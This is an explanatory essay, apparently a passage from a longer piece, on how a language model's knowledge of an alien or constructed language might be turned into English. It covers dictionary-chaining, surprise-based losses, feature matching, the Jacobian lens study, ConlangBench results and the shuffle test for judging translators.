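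These counterexamples show that a training method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst case, using simple imagined predictors. But an engineer who has only the model's answers could not tell whether the method had failed.

### Following a word down to hydrogen

The suggestion of repeated querying doesn't specify what to ask. A procedure for a made-up Alienese word, "yelm", might go like this:

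1. **Ask for a definition in Alienese.** The library presumably includes dictionaries, which an engineer could recognise from their long lists of headwords, each with a short text. The engineer copies this layout, adds "yelm" as the next headword, and lets the model continue.
2. **Follow the chain.** The engineer does the same for each unfamiliar word in the answer. If every definition adds five new words, three rounds give 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 words. Human dictionaries for learners define nearly everything with about two thousand words, so the chain should start to repeat itself before it becomes unmanageable.
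3. **Stop at the anchors,** such as numerals, elements and water.
4. **Rebuild the definition in English,** starting from the anchors and working back up to "yelm".
5. **Check it.** The engineer uses the result to translate other sentences about yelms and sees whether they make sense, then repeats the process with differently worded questions.

The first two steps use only Alienese, so ordinary training prepares the model well for them. The trouble begins at the fourth. After replacing the anchors, the engineer might have this:

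> A yelm is a ___ that ___ on a ___. It is 84 percent water by mass. ___ ___ it and carry away its ___.

Even supplying "carry away" is generous, because it assumes that the engineer has traced a word for carrying to mass and distance, which physics books connect to numbers. The other gaps may be harder to fill. "Grow" could be defined using "living", and "living" using "grow". Every dictionary contains such circles, because it defines a limited set of words in terms of one another. The engineer can use mass ratios and atomic numbers to get out of a circle only if some chain of definitions connects them to a word in it.

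So someone has to choose English words for "grow" and "living". If the engineer asks the model to choose them, the procedure assumes the link between the languages that it was meant to find. If the engineer chooses them by comparing how the words are used, the engineer is doing the translating and using the model only as a convenient reference.

A convenient library would still be useful. Quine's linguist learned more by asking questions than by listening, and a fluent model lets an engineer ask questions. Once the engineer has identified the Alienese for "yes", "no" and a simple question, the model can answer questions that no alien author wrote down. The engineer could request a thousand sentences that combine an unknown verb with "hydrogen", "oxygen" and "water". The answers would be predictions of what an alien would write, so they would add no evidence to the library, but they could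 bring together evidence scattered across millions of pages.

The consistency check would catch many careless mistakes, but it would miss cases where the model consistently swapped two similar words or invented a coherent story to fit the known passages.

### Scoring by surprise and comparing features

A commenter on Christiano's post proposed a way to train a translator without a human judge. Take an English text whose opening already has a Klingon translation. A translator model sees only the rest of the English and produces Klingon for it. The fluent Klingon model then reads the translated opening followed by this output, and its surprise is the translator's loss:

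loss = −log p(Klingon output | Klingon opening).

The translator can't see the Klingon opening, so it has to use the English to work out what would fit. If the text is about a battle, Klingon about farming will score badly. The method therefore rewards the translator for conveying the subject, but it also penalises a correct translation of anything unexpected. If a captain eats his map in the English text, the translator will score better by writing that he ate his dinner. The method also needs a translated opening to start from. The commenter guessed that the method could start with gibberish and improve, but didn't claim that it would teach a model to explain what a phrase means.

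A commenter on cubefox's question suggested another approach, which looks for the translation inside a model instead of asking for it. The commenter imagined two models of English, one trained on scientific papers and the other on old literature. Each splits text into tokens differently, and the list showing which words the second model's tokens stand for is lost. The commenter would train a new model on both sets of tokens, then use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler features. Features that respond to tokens from both sets would suggest which tokens mean the same thing. The commenter thought this was viable, but somewhat harder than "just ask the LLM".

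For Alienese, an engineer would look for a feature that responds both to English passages about hydrogen and to some Alienese word. Earlier work on multilingual models found that networks can share such features between human languages. But the feature might stand for something broader than hydrogen, such as any substance in a list. This is a risk because the small networks trained on modular addition used the same internal directions for both languages but couldn't match individual numbers across them.

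### What a model can put into words

In experiments, models have failed to state in one language what they learned in another. In the 2025 test with two artificial languages, a model transferred years from one to the other but not cities. More recent work examines why a network can report only some of what it represents.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool called the Jacobian lens and used it mainly on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each layer, the network represents its current position in the text as a list of numbers, h. The lens measures how a small change in that list affects the final layer, at the same word or any later one, and averages this over a thousand passages:

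J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(current layer).

Combined with the table the model uses to turn its final layer into words, J ranks the words that the current state generally disposes the model to say, now or later. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. When the model was halfway through writing "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in several layers.

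They then tested whether these patterns control what the model reports. They asked it to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the pattern for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many such trials, the replacement word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

Most of what the network represents about a concept lies outside these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the network's activity when someone asked it about a concept, and split that activity into the part that a few lens patterns could reproduce and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Yet swapping it put the new word among the top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest at the same strength did so in 5%.

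In another test, closer to translation, the model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, it answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When asked for the word's part of speech instead, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three points in the same passage. The model had used the property of being an adjective in both cases, but the name for that property became available only when the question required it.

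This partly supports the idea of drawing knowledge out by questioning. A model might use the meaning of an Alienese word without having the English word ready, and a well-chosen question might make the English word available. But the model learned the word "adjective" from English books that discuss English grammar. No English book discusses yelms, so training would not have connected a question about yelms to the right English words.

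An engineer could use the lens to look for that connection without trusting the model's answers. The engineer would calculate the lens from English text, then apply it while the model reads Alienese. If "hydrogen" and "oxygen" appeared during passages that decoders already knew to be about water, that would be good evidence of a shared representation. Their absence would be weaker evidence against one, because the lens only approximates what the model can report. The basic lens also covers only single-token words, which would exclude many of the descriptions that alien terms need. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so researchers outside Anthropic can at least try the method.

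### Klingon without imagination

Existing models can already translate some Klingon because enthusiasts have published dictionaries and translated texts. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 constructed languages, or conlangs. Five, including Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya, have largely invented vocabularies. The other 16 adapt words from natural languages, as Esperanto does. The paper uses chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters and words match a reference translation.

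Copying the original sentence earns some points on this measure, especially when the languages share words, so the middle rows of the table subtract the score for copying. An open-weight model is one whose internal numbers anyone can download.

| Measure | Invented vocabulary | Borrowed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, from English | 9.2 | 21.3 |
| Open-weight models, into English | 14.5 | 35.2 |
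| Open-weight models, from English, above copying | −1.8 | 5.9 |
| Open-weight models, into English, above copying | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| Two proprietary models, from English, above copying | 15.6 | 22.6 |
| Two proprietary models, into English, above copying | 31.1 | 33.8 |
| Gain from a word list, Qwen3.5-9B | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Gain from a word list, OLMo-2-13B | 8.2 | 6.2 |

For languages with invented words, the open-weight models translated from English so poorly that repeating the English would have scored better. Asked for the Klingon for "A woman is reading", one of them produced "nuqneH", a well-known greeting. Only the two proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, got it right. They also translated into English nearly as well from languages with invented vocabularies as from those with borrowed ones. Their training text may well have included the published Klingon dictionaries and translations,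 so this isn't evidence that they had learned Klingon from Klingon text alone.

For each word in a sentence, Jeong and colleagues gave the model the dictionary entry with the most similar spelling, then asked it to translate the sentence into English. These word lists helped both models more with invented vocabularies, where the models had fewer other clues. A decoder who had worked out some Alienese words could supply them in the same way, but the list would lack the words that the anchors didn't help decode.

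The researchers estimated how often each conlang occurred in the training text of OLMo-2. For conlangs with borrowed vocabularies, the model translated better the more of the language it had read, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 in the two directions. For those with invented vocabularies, scores stayed about the same however much it had read. This suggests that text without familiar words did little to connect the languages, though five languages are a small sample and the model had read far too little of any of them to become fluent.

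Training on about a million tokens of translated sentences raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores from 7.9 to 56.5 for translation into Klingon and from 9.7 to 55.4 for translation into English. Its representations of conlang words also became more similar to those of their English meanings. So the network could link an invented vocabulary to English once it had translated examples, which the astronomers don't have.

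It would be more informative to train a model on a huge amount of text in a constructed language (conlang) with no translations. One participant in the discussion proposed using a conlang created after a model's training data ends, but another replied that no conlang has enough text. Even the largest Esperanto collections they knew of were less than 0.1% the size of those for most major languages.

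### Putting the sentences out of order

Someone who can't check a translation against the original can still check whether the English makes sense, but that isn't enough by itself, because a model can invent fluent English. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) reports that when models translated whole Wikipedia articles from languages with little online text, the small model GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-5 on the quality of its English, in part because it had made things up.

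Their alternative is the shuffle test. The translator works on one segment at a time, such as a sentence or one speaker's turn, without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translated segments in their original order with the same segments shuffled. If the translator invents each segment independently, the original order should make no more sense than any other. For a translation T with segments t₁ … t_k, the loss is

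loss(T) = (1 / (k! − 1)) × Σ ρ(T, shuffled T),

where the sum covers every order except the original, and ρ is 1 if the judge finds the shuffled version more plausible and 0 otherwise. The score is one minus the loss, so guessing gives 0.5.

In an imagined conversation between two whales, one suggests a dive, the other answers that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, the first says it was fifty, and the second agrees to go after ten more. These four turns have 4! − 1 = 23 other orders. If the judge prefers three of them to the original, the loss is 3/23, and the score is about 0.87. In practice, Paradise and colleagues used ten random orders per text and ran each comparison twice, because some models tend to favour whichever version comes first. Their judge, GPT-5, could identify the original order of English Wikipedia paragraphs 96% of the time.

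They tried the test on ten human languages with small Wikipedias and on ten languages that GPT-5 invented for imaginary aliens. One alien species splits into as many as 64 stone shards that share a mind and talk through vibrations in rock. Another can briefly reverse its experience of time, so listeners hear replies in advance. GPT-5 also wrote ten texts in each language, with English versions as references.

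For each invented language, the translators' prompt included a full description of the language and its speakers' culture, between 67,000 and 88,000 characters long. The experiment therefore tests whether shuffling can measure translation quality, not whether a model can translate an alien language without a dictionary.

Paradise and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each translation against the reference. They averaged these ratings and the shuffle scores by translator and by language, and calculated how closely the two measures agreed.

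| Correlation between shuffle and reference scores | Invented languages | Human languages |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged by translator | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Averaged by language | 0.94 | 0.86 |

For individual translations of the Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54, so the test is much better at ranking translators over many texts than at showing whether a particular passage is right. The English Wikipedia articles used as references were not exact translations, which probably lowered the agreement. GPT-5 created the invented languages, wrote their references, judged the order and was also one of the translators. Agreement might be lower with texts that a language model hadn't written.

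A good translator can fail the test if the messages make as much sense in any order. For example, a perfect translation of cows that only repeat "I'm here. Where are you?" would score about 0.5. A bad translator can pass if every segment begins with a number, because translating just the numbers is enough to show the order. A reader would notice that at once, but would miss it if the translator consistently swapped the names of two similar fish. A reader might also miss "My parent divided last spring" being mistranslated as "My parents divorced last spring", since both could fit the story equally well.

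More text wouldn't solve this. Paradise and colleagues prove that if a learner picks the translator with the lowest loss on m texts from a set F of candidates, then with 99% probability its true loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most

√((10 + 2 ln |F|) / m).

For the 100,000-word dictionaries discussed earlier, about 210 million texts would reduce the difference to 0.1, and the alien library could supply that many short passages. But the guarantee covers only the loss, so if a wrong dictionary has the same loss as the right one, the learner may choose either, however many texts it reads.

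Their theory also allows the loss to include observations, such as where a whale was or how warm the water was. For Alienese, the available observations are mostly astronomical and physical, such as the positions of pulsars that could settle which word means "left". Paradise and colleagues expect talking to the animals to be especially useful in some cases, including fine distinctions between words. The astronomers could ask the aliens about the two fish, but the star is many light years away, so a reply would take decades.
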